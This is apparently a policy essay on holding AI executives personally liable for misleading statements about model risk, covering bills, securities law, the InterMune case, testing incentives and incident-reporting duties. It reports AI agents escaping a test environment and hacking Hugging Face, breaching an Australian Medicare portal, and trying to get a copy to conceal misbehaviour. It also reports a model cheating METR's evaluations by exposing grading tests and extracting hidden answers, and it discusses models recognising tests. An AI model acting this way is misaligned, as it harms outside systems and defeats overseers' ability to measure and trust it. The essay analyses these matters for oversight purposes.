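Florida prosecutors are also investigating whether ChatGPT's part in a mass shooting amounted to a crime. They opened the investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The investigation was still under way when the state sued, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. It concerns help ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman, not what OpenAI told anyone about the risk. In September Uthmeier called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which would again punish the company rather than its leaders.

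Pao and colleagues report that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered companies offering companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about the products' features and negative effects. The recipients included OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders are not evidence of wrongdoing. But because the answers go to a federal agency, an executive who knowingly gave a false one could face prison under Section 1001, even if the original statement to parents carried no criminal penalty.

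### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers introduced several AI bills in 2026, mostly after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bills target different conduct.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main target | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Building forbidden systems | Up to 20 years in prison for executives and others, and loss of the company's charter |
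| A bill on hacking by AI agents | Hawley and Murphy | Harm | Criminal and civil liability for developers and operators |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan and Obernolte | Catastrophic risk | Independent audits and government power to intervene |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Loss of control | Developers must be able to shut down their models and must report certain incidents |

The Sanders-Casar bill has the harshest penalties for individuals. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the bill would ban any system that surpasses human cognitive performance on most tasks or could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A developer would need a federal charter and government approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Bernie Sanders said he modeled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

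A prison term for building a forbidden system could encourage misreporting. If a safety evaluation suggested that a model in training had crossed the bill's threshold, reporting the result could amount to confessing to a crime, so an executive would have a strong reason to dispute the test or hide the result. The bill would partly counter this by giving regulators full access to a developer's systems, staff and facilities, so they would depend less on what executives told them. A reduced penalty for developers that stopped and reported promptly would also help.

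The bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would instead base liability on harm. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A penalty for harm gives executives a reason to prevent hacking but does not reward them for disclosing an attack that nobody has traced to their model.

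The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to an ordinary reporting law. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, developers would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep technical records, including the model itself, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened. Such a duty could expose executives to prison without any new criminal penalty, because a deliberate lie in a required federal report would fall under Section 1001. Concealing an incident could also violate Section 1001, since the law would create a duty to disclose. The preserved records would help prove what had been hidden. Personal liability for misreporting in the United States may therefore depend more on whether Congress requires developers to report to a federal agency than on whether it creates a new offense.

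Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Scripps News said the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Congress could also weaken the existing rules by overriding state law, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. If a federal law displaced SB 53 without including its own ban on misleading statements, investors could still rely on securities law, and customers on whatever consumer protection law survived. People who are neither investors nor customers would lose the only one of these state protections written to address catastrophes.

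### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House, the Associated Press reported. The companies committed to internal risk controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot punish a company or an executive merely for ignoring it.

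Lying about following the accord, however, could break several laws. A chief executive who falsely told investors that an outside auditor had examined the company's safety controls could be liable under Rule 10b-5 if the claim was material. The same statement could violate SB 53, because it describes how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The FTC could treat it as deceptive if customers relied on it. The agency has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary program for protecting Europeans' data, although most ended in orders to stop rather than fines.

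The accord creates little liability by itself, but each detailed claim of compliance would add some. An executive's risk would depend on the wording, since "We have appointed an outside auditor" is easy to check, while "We have robust internal controls" would probably count as puffery. Breaking a promise is not fraud if the company meant to keep it when it signed, so an executive who quietly dropped the audit would be at risk only after claiming, or clearly implying, that it was still taking place.

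### The argument over personal penalties

Tsetis supports personal liability partly because of his experience as a co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He says that being legally responsible for the supplements' safety kept him awake at night. In his view, a safety checklist only specifies what to test, while personal liability makes a company's leaders worry about what the checklist omits. It also gives them a reason to make sure they hear bad news before colleagues soften it.

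That is an advantage over the narrow test certificate discussed earlier, which covers only the listed tests. But Tsetis's evidence is one founder's recollection of a successful business. Supplements also come under food and drug law, which includes the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and their dangers are much better understood than those of a new AI model.

Tsetis would hold executives responsible if they knowingly released a system that posed serious risks, ignored or underfunded their safety teams, or hid problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. A court could judge whether executives hid problems by comparing what they knew with what they disclosed. To judge whether they underfunded a safety team, it would need to know how much spending is enough, and neither Tsetis nor any regulator has said. Tsetis also leaves open whether the penalties should be civil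 or criminal.

Small (2026) reports in *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks* that Uthmeier made a simpler case, saying that ChatGPT was hurting people, that parents were being misled, and that "they need to pay for it." "They" covers both Altman and OpenAI, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A large judgment against OpenAI would compensate victims whether or not Altman was also liable, so the reason to pursue him must be deterrence or blame.

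The best-known opponent is Trump, who opposes any restriction on AI. He told the United Nations in September that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". That is an argument against rules that slow development, such as the Sanders-Casar ban, but it has little force against a penalty for lying, because a developer could describe its test results accurately and still release the same model on the same day.

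Executives might also argue that it is unfair to punish one person for risks that competition forces on the whole industry. That defense is harder to use because Altman and Amodei both told the UN Security Council in September that their companies were prepared to slow down if safety required it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the same meeting that the race "is the product of choices". Even if he is wrong and no company could safely slow down alone, competition would explain why an executive shortened a test but would not excuse telling the public that the test had been completed.

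## Why a false statement about AI risk is hard to prove

Investors who accuse an AI executive of misstating a model's risks will have trouble proving that the statement was false, that the executive knew this, that the statement was important, and that it harmed them. Regulators and prosecutors do not always have to prove all four, but they still have to show that the statement was false or misleading.

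### Falsity, knowledge, importance and harm

Proving *falsity* requires a standard to compare the statement with. Developers report on safety mainly in system cards, which they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The central claim is often a judgment that the model has not reached a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework. OpenAI's disputed judgment about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex is an example. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons, but it did not conclude that the model had. Nobody could prove either company's statement wrong without first settling how to measure the ability in question.

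These judgments are also opinions, and under *Omnicare* a claimant must usually challenge the basis for a sincere opinion rather than the opinion itself. The company holds the evidence about that basis. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that verifying the safety of the most powerful models falls largely to the developers or to evaluators they hire. A developer that chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish can leave outsiders unaware that anything is missing.

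*Knowledge* is hard to prove when the experts disagree. Suppose three of a developer's researchers find a test result alarming and four think the test was faulty. An executive who repeats the majority's view has not lied, even if the minority turns out to be right. A claimant would need evidence like the Gree executives' messages, showing that the executive privately agreed with the minority.

*Importance* depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. If a test result suggests a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, the expected loss is $1 billion, and investors would want to know. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected loss is $1 million, which a large company could ignore. Experts might defend either estimate from the same test. Under *Matrixx*, a company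 cannot dismiss a few bad results merely because they are not statistically significant, but the ruling does not help a court choose between the two estimates.

Harm may come years after the statement, or never. Investors generally have to sue within five years of a securities fraud, and prosecutors have about as long to charge most federal crimes. By the time harm occurs, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and unless it kept a copy, nobody can repeat the tests. If no accident happens, even a badly mistaken safety claim will look right.

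### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer puts a model through *n* independent tests and sees no dangerous failure. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with that record, statisticians commonly set the chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. A model that fails that often would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in 20. If customers use the model 10 million times a day, the clean record is consistent with as many as 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

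An executive can therefore truthfully say "we saw no failures in 1,000 tests" even when the evidence does not support "the model does not do this". A claimant might prove that the second statement overstated the evidence without proving that the model ever failed. A careful executive would make only the first statement and let listeners wrongly infer the second.

Even the 3/*n* bound is too low if the tests are not independent. A developer that runs 20 scenarios 50 times each has done 1,000 tests, but if the model responds to each scenario in the same way every time, those tests provide only as much information as 20 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14%. Real users also behave differently from testers. They connect the model to other software, hold longer conversations and reword requests that it has refused. A failure rate of one in 10,000 also offers little protection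 against a hacker who can automate 10,000 attempts.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 900 of 1,000 tests. Only the other 100 provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, so the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If the model recognizes all 1,000, the tests place no limit on its failure rate. The developer may not know how many tests the model recognized.

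### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tried to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

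The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. For the same reasons, it did not believe the model had reached the "Critical" threshold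 for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

Earlier measurements were imprecise too. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. More tests could have narrowed that range, but they would not settle whether a right answer reached by cheating shows an ability or a fault.

If an executive told investors that outside testers had measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, a claim that the statement was false would fail, because the figure is accurate and comes from METR's standard method. Investors would have a better argument that the statement was a half-truth, because it left out the two higher figures and METR's warning about all three.

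METR's report was also not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said it understood the review to be about confidentiality and had not changed its conclusions, but it cautioned the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight. If an executive called the evaluation an independent audit, that claim would be much easier to disprove than one about the model's abilities.

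### The InterMune press release

Scott Harkonen's prosecution tested whether an executive's interpretation of scientific data can be fraud. He was chief executive of the drug company InterMune, whose main product, Actimmune, was approved for two rare childhood diseases. He hoped to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, at about $50,000 per patient a year. The Justice Department set out the evidence against him in a 2013 brief to the Supreme Court.

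InterMune ran a randomized trial and wrote down its goals in advance. The main goal was to show that patients on the drug lived longer without their lungs getting worse. That result had a p-value of 0.52, meaning that if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. InterMune had set 0.05 as the limit for statistical significance. The trial also missed all ten secondary goals, including survival. Deaths were 40% lower among patients on the drug, but the p-value was 0.084.

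The company then analyzed groups of patients that its plan had not specified. On the third attempt, it found that six of 126 patients with mild to moderate disease had died on the drug, compared with 21 of 128 on a placebo (p = 0.004). But among patients with severe disease, the death rate was higher on the drug than on the placebo. Prosecution witnesses told the jury that such after-the-fact analyses are unreliable, because someone who tries enough of them will find a pattern. In 20 independent comparisons of a useless drug, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

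In August 2002 Harkonen issued a press release saying that the trial data demonstrated a survival benefit. Its subheading read "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". The release disclosed that the main result was not significant, but not that the company had found the 70% figure only after seeing the data. Harkonen had not let anyone with clinical or statistical expertise review a complete draft.

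A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud in 2009 and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. In a news report reposted by PharmaGossip (2011), Harkonen's lawyer said that the government had sought ten years in prison but that the judge found no evidence of loss or harm to anyone.

Some scientists thought the case criminalized a legitimate interpretation. In statements Harkonen submitted at sentencing, experts said a survival benefit was a reasonable inference from inconclusive data. His lawyer told Scrip that a 40% improvement would be a huge benefit in a disease that kills patients within two to three years. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2013), argued that the First Amendment protects interpretations that reasonable scientists could debate. A group of scientists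 and academics also filed a brief, but the Supreme Court (2013) declined to hear his appeal. InterMune stopped a larger trial in 2007 after finding no survival benefit, but that result could not establish what a reasonable scientist would have concluded in 2002.

The appeals court accepted that "genuine debates of any sort are, by definition, not fraudulent", but upheld Harkonen's conviction. He had called no expert at trial to defend his interpretation, and the court would not overturn the verdict on evidence the jury had never considered.

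President Trump pardoned Harkonen on January 19, 2021 (Department of Justice, *Pardons Granted by President Donald J. Trump (2017-2021)*). But a Delaware court ruled that the pardon "does not erase the conviction", so InterMune did not have to indemnify him for his defense costs (Kim, 2023, *Del. Judge Says InterMune Doesn't Have To Indemnify Ex-CEO*). The following year the court rejected his attempt to avoid repaying nearly $6 million in legal fees (Montgomery, 2024, *Chancery Denies Ex-InterMune CEO $6M Legal Fee Right*), about 300 times his fine.

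Under the appeals court's reasoning, an AI executive can choose the more favorable side of a real scientific dispute, but may commit fraud by hiding how the company produced the favorable result. The Harkonen prosecutors could use InterMune's written plan to show which analyses the company had chosen before seeing the data. AI developers often have no such plan. A developer without one can try several prompts, scoring rules and versions of a model, then publish the most reassuring result, and a prosecutor will struggle to show that a different result was the one that counted.

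### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A claim about the resources a company commits to safety should be easier to check than a claim about danger. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" means computing power, mostly time on specialized chips.

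For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people familiar with the team. They said it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. The sources disagreed about whether the problems were there from the start or worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

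Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, calls the promise a material representation that "appears to be flat-out false", and notes that OpenAI was raising money from investors at the time. Meyer, a former chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also cites a remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that 20% had "never been realistic". The remark would be strong evidence of fraud if OpenAI's leaders believed that when they made the promise, but if they realized it only later, it would be evidence that they broke a promise they had meant to keep.

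Even the size of the promise is open to dispute. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 5% a year, 20% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, a team that had received 1% after ten months was on track. OpenAI's computing records could show how much the team received, but they could not show whether that was less than it had been promised by then.

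The promise falls between the easiest and hardest to check of these developer statements:

| Statement, from most to least checkable | What could settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets | Account logs and the targets' records | Identifying who the hackers worked for |
| OpenAI's tests found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex | Test results | The tests were substitutes for a direct measurement |
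| OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing power to controlling future AI | Computing records and messages from 2023 | No agreed timetable or method of counting |
| OpenAI is "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 | Its safety framework and release records | Ambiguous wording in the framework |
| Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Its researchers' internal assessments | "May" fits almost any outcome |
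| Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | Private messages in which he gives another figure | No test can reveal the true chance |
| Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "We need to keep elevating our safety work" | Nothing | It expresses an aim |

Amodei's estimate is more informative than most of the statements above because the public can learn from it how worried he is. But the only practical way to prove it false would be to show that he did not believe it. A rule that rewarded only checkable statements would discourage executives from giving such estimates.

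### Why an executive may prefer not to test

If the law punishes only executives who knew about a danger, an executive who tests for dangers takes on a legal risk that she could avoid by not testing. Suppose she will earn $10 million if a model launches on time. There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, which a thorough test would certainly find. If she reports the flaw, the launch is delayed and she loses the $10 million. If she hides it, she has a 30% chance of a penalty equivalent to losing $40 million, so the expected cost is $12 million.

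| Choice | Gain if there is no flaw (80%) | Gain if there is a flaw (20%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Test and report | $10 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Test and hide any flaw | $10 million | −$2 million | $7.6 million |

Once an executive has tested the model, the penalty makes honesty her better choice, but she would do best not to test it. Doubling the penalty would lower only the bottom row. The doctrine of willful blindness probably wouldn't apply to her either, because it requires a belief that the flaw very probably exists, and she thinks the chance is only 20%.

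The table leaves out what an accident would cost her. If an undetected flaw had a 10% chance of causing an accident while she was still in charge, testing and reporting would be the better choice only if that accident cost her more than $100 million. Testing would also be more attractive if an unfavorable result led to a shorter delay, or if customers refused to buy an untested model.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. Under US law, a company can be negligent even if it follows common practice, because courts ask what was reasonable. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs didn't carry one. For the same reason, an AI developer could be negligent if it fails to run an obvious safety test. But a negligence claim normally requires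 an injury, and the company usually pays, so the risk of a claim may not change an executive's decision.

Kierans and colleagues also cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Tokyo Electric Power had calculated how high a tsunami could reach, and its shareholders later used the calculation against its executives. The shareholders would have had less evidence if the company had never done the calculation.

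### Vaguer system cards

Developers that do run tests can reduce their legal risk by describing the results less precisely. The statement "The model gave usable instructions in 3 of 1,000 attempts" is false if the number was 30, but "The model showed limited ability in our testing" could describe either result. Lawyers already advise AI companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public, and researchers and customers would learn very little from a system card written that way.

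Less disclosure would also harm outside evaluators, who depend on developers to tell them about problems inside the company. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had detected and shared them, but it warned that if future models showed far fewer such problems, they might have learned to evade detection. If a system card listed fewer incidents, an outsider would therefore have trouble telling whether the model was safer, whether it hid its behavior better, or whether lawyers had removed the details.

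The effect of personal liability on system cards is uncertain. Developers publish detailed results partly to attract customers and researchers, and laws such as SB 53 already require large developers to publish summaries. Liability limited to knowingly false statements should not deter an honest executive from giving details, but one who expects courts to make mistakes may still prefer vague wording.

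### Whether mandatory testing removes both problems

Supporters of mandatory testing can reply that if the law requires the test and a numerical result, an executive cannot avoid learning the result or describe it vaguely. In the example above, a penalty for skipping the test with an expected cost of $3 million would reduce the gain from not testing to $7 million. Testing and reporting would then be the best choice, with a gain of $8 million.

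This works well for a known danger with a standard test, but a developer can comply without trying hard to find the danger. METR notes that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats. Instructions can also affect how much of a dangerous ability a model shows, so a developer could run the required test with a weak prompt and truthfully report a low score. A regulator could specify the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, but developers could then train models to do well on that exact test, making the score a less reliable guide to how the models behave elsewhere.

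Mandatory tests also cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. For any other danger, an executive still faces the choices in the payoff table and may do best by not testing. Regulators could add tests as new dangers emerge, but they would often have to learn about those dangers from the developers.

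## Reporting duties that could be enforced against individuals

A duty to report events can cover some dangers that required tests do not, because a developer can record what a model did even if nobody predicted it.

A reporting duty is easiest to enforce if a breach doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Under a law that requires developers to report "serious" incidents, an executive who stays silent can argue that the incident was minor. If the law instead requires a report whenever a model opens non-public files on another organization's computer without permission, prosecutors need to prove only that this happened, that the responsible person knew, and that no report arrived by the deadline.

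### Five parts of a provable duty

| Duty | Main evidence | Closest precedent | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report events on a fixed list by a deadline | A record of the event, and no notice | Nuclear and product-safety reporting laws | Classifying the event as something not on the list |
| Keep test records and activity logs | Missing or altered files | Standards for aviation software | Never searching the logs, or discussing results only by phone |
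| State which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, with all results | A test that appears in the logs but not in the statement | The US law on registering drug trials and posting their results | Calling an unfavorable test a practice run |
| Name an officer for each duty | The officer's signed acceptance and the messages he or she received | Britain's Senior Managers Regime | Naming someone who has no power to act |
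| Correct errors promptly and honestly, in return for a lower penalty | The dates when the company found the error and corrected it | The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days | Waiting to see whether anyone notices |

OpenAI's classification of an incident has already affected what it disclosed. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident. A list of specific actions, such as "the model posted to an outside website without permission", leaves less room for that argument than a category such as "security incident". No list can anticipate everything, so the law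 could add a general duty to report other dangerous behavior but enforce it only against the company.

On September 16, OpenAI published its own reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behavior. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which are the most likely to affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the July attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports.

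The rules are also voluntary. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no explicit standards for disclosing such incidents, and reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. OpenAI was previously slow to disclose incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates of May 25, July 9 and August 9 for incidents in the September reports, so OpenAI took 38 to 114 days to publish them.

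Records make the other duties enforceable. Kierans and colleagues cite the aviation software standard DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. For an AI model, traceability would let an auditor follow each published test result back to the model version, the prompt, the scoring rule and the raw output. The law should also require developers to search their logs within a set time, because an executive could otherwise avoid learning of a reportable event by never looking for one.

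The *test statement* is a version of the test certificate described earlier. It would work better if the developer also had to register its tests before running them. A prosecutor could then compare the registered list with the published results, as Harkonen's prosecutors did with InterMune's trial plan. Drug trials show that such a duty also needs enforcement. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that only about 41% of the trials covered by the US law had posted results within the one-year deadline. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone for missing the deadline.

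The penalty for a late report should be lower than the expected cost of staying silent, but above zero so that officers have a financial reason to meet the deadline. Suppose an officer realizes she has missed a deadline. If she stays silent, she has a one in three chance of being caught and paying $900,000. Her expected cost is $300,000, so she will come forward only if the penalty for reporting late is below that. As with the clawback described earlier, the reduced penalty should no longer be available once an outsider starts asking. Someone who knowingly filed a false report could also earn a reduction by correcting it, but not immunity.

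### The Australian health portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is a good test of these duties because documents show when the company knew about it. On November 23, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline.

- **June 18 (June 19 in Australia):** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.
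- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally. It found the breach during a review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face attack.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- **September 11:** Agency staff saw the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
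- **September 15:** The agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline.
- **September 19:** The prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Its six public reports on September 16 did not appear to mention the Australian breach, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

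Suppose a law had required OpenAI to notify the affected organization and a government authority within 72 hours whenever a model obtained non-public data without permission, and to name an officer responsible for sending the notice.

The first problem is deciding when the 72 hours begin. If they began with the breach, the deadline would have been June 21, long before OpenAI says it discovered what had happened, and an officer could be punished for failing to report something they did not know about. If they began only when OpenAI finished investigating, the company could have set its own deadline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) notes that OpenAI had intended to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation.

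A better starting point is the first internal record that describes a listed event. That record existed by August 12, so the notice would have been due on August 15 at the latest, and OpenAI's email was at least 26 days late.

The August record would prove that someone on the security team *knew*, but not that the named officer did. The law should therefore require staff to send every such record to the officer immediately, and treat delivery as notice. Personal liability would then depend on where the warning stopped:

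| What happened to the warning | Who would be liable |
|---|---|
| The officer received it and did nothing | The officer |
| Staff did not send it because the officer had never set up a way to do so | The officer, for failing to take reasonable steps |
| An employee deliberately kept it from an officer whose system worked | The employee |
| The officer tried to notify Australia and the chief executive stopped her | The chief executive |

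The published timeline does not show which of these is closest to what happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His account explains why OpenAI wrote to a cybersecurity inbox, but not why it waited four weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

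Altman would not be liable simply because he runs OpenAI. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that he met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. The meeting would be important evidence only if Altman already knew about the breach.

The case also supports using a fixed list of reportable incidents. Services Australia, the victim, rated the breach's impact as "low", so OpenAI could have cited that rating in its defense if the duty had been to report "serious" incidents. California's SB 53 probably did not require a report, because its list covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

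A 72-hour deadline appears practical where monitoring works. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert the state government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The law should also specify a contact point that someone monitors constantly, because nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office learning of it.

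Reporting duties would be harder to enforce across borders. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. But an Australian regulator could have as much trouble reaching an officer in California as Ofcom had with 4chan. A US law requiring notice to both a federal agency and foreign victims would be easier to enforce against that officer.

### Employees who report breaches

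Victims sometimes discover incidents themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Services Australia appears to have learned of its breach only from OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had said nothing, the breach would probably have stayed secret unless an employee revealed it.

Employees often expose financial fraud. In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who exposed alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Leaving aside frauds that the companies revealed themselves, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of what the government recovers, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that money encourages employees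 to come forward, although health care may differ in other ways. Whistleblowers also had much to lose. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or having their duties changed.

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was $279 million. However, the tip must concern a violation of securities law, and failing to tell a foreign government about a breach is not in itself such a violation.

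State penalties may be too small to pay for similar awards. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be only $300,000. By comparison, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

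In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements made staff get the company's consent before giving information to regulators and waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, from obstructing such disclosures. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Under the rule, the SEC can act against an agreement that silences staff even if it can't prove that the company hid anything.

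SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A software engineer who happens to see a worrying log may not be covered. Sayidali and colleagues also object to the high threshold for catastrophic risk, which a breach like the one in Australia would not meet.

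The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it would also protect contractors and former staff but would not offer awards. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in September, and it was still pending on November 5.

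Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Senate failed to open debate on that bill in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If both bills lapse in January, supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

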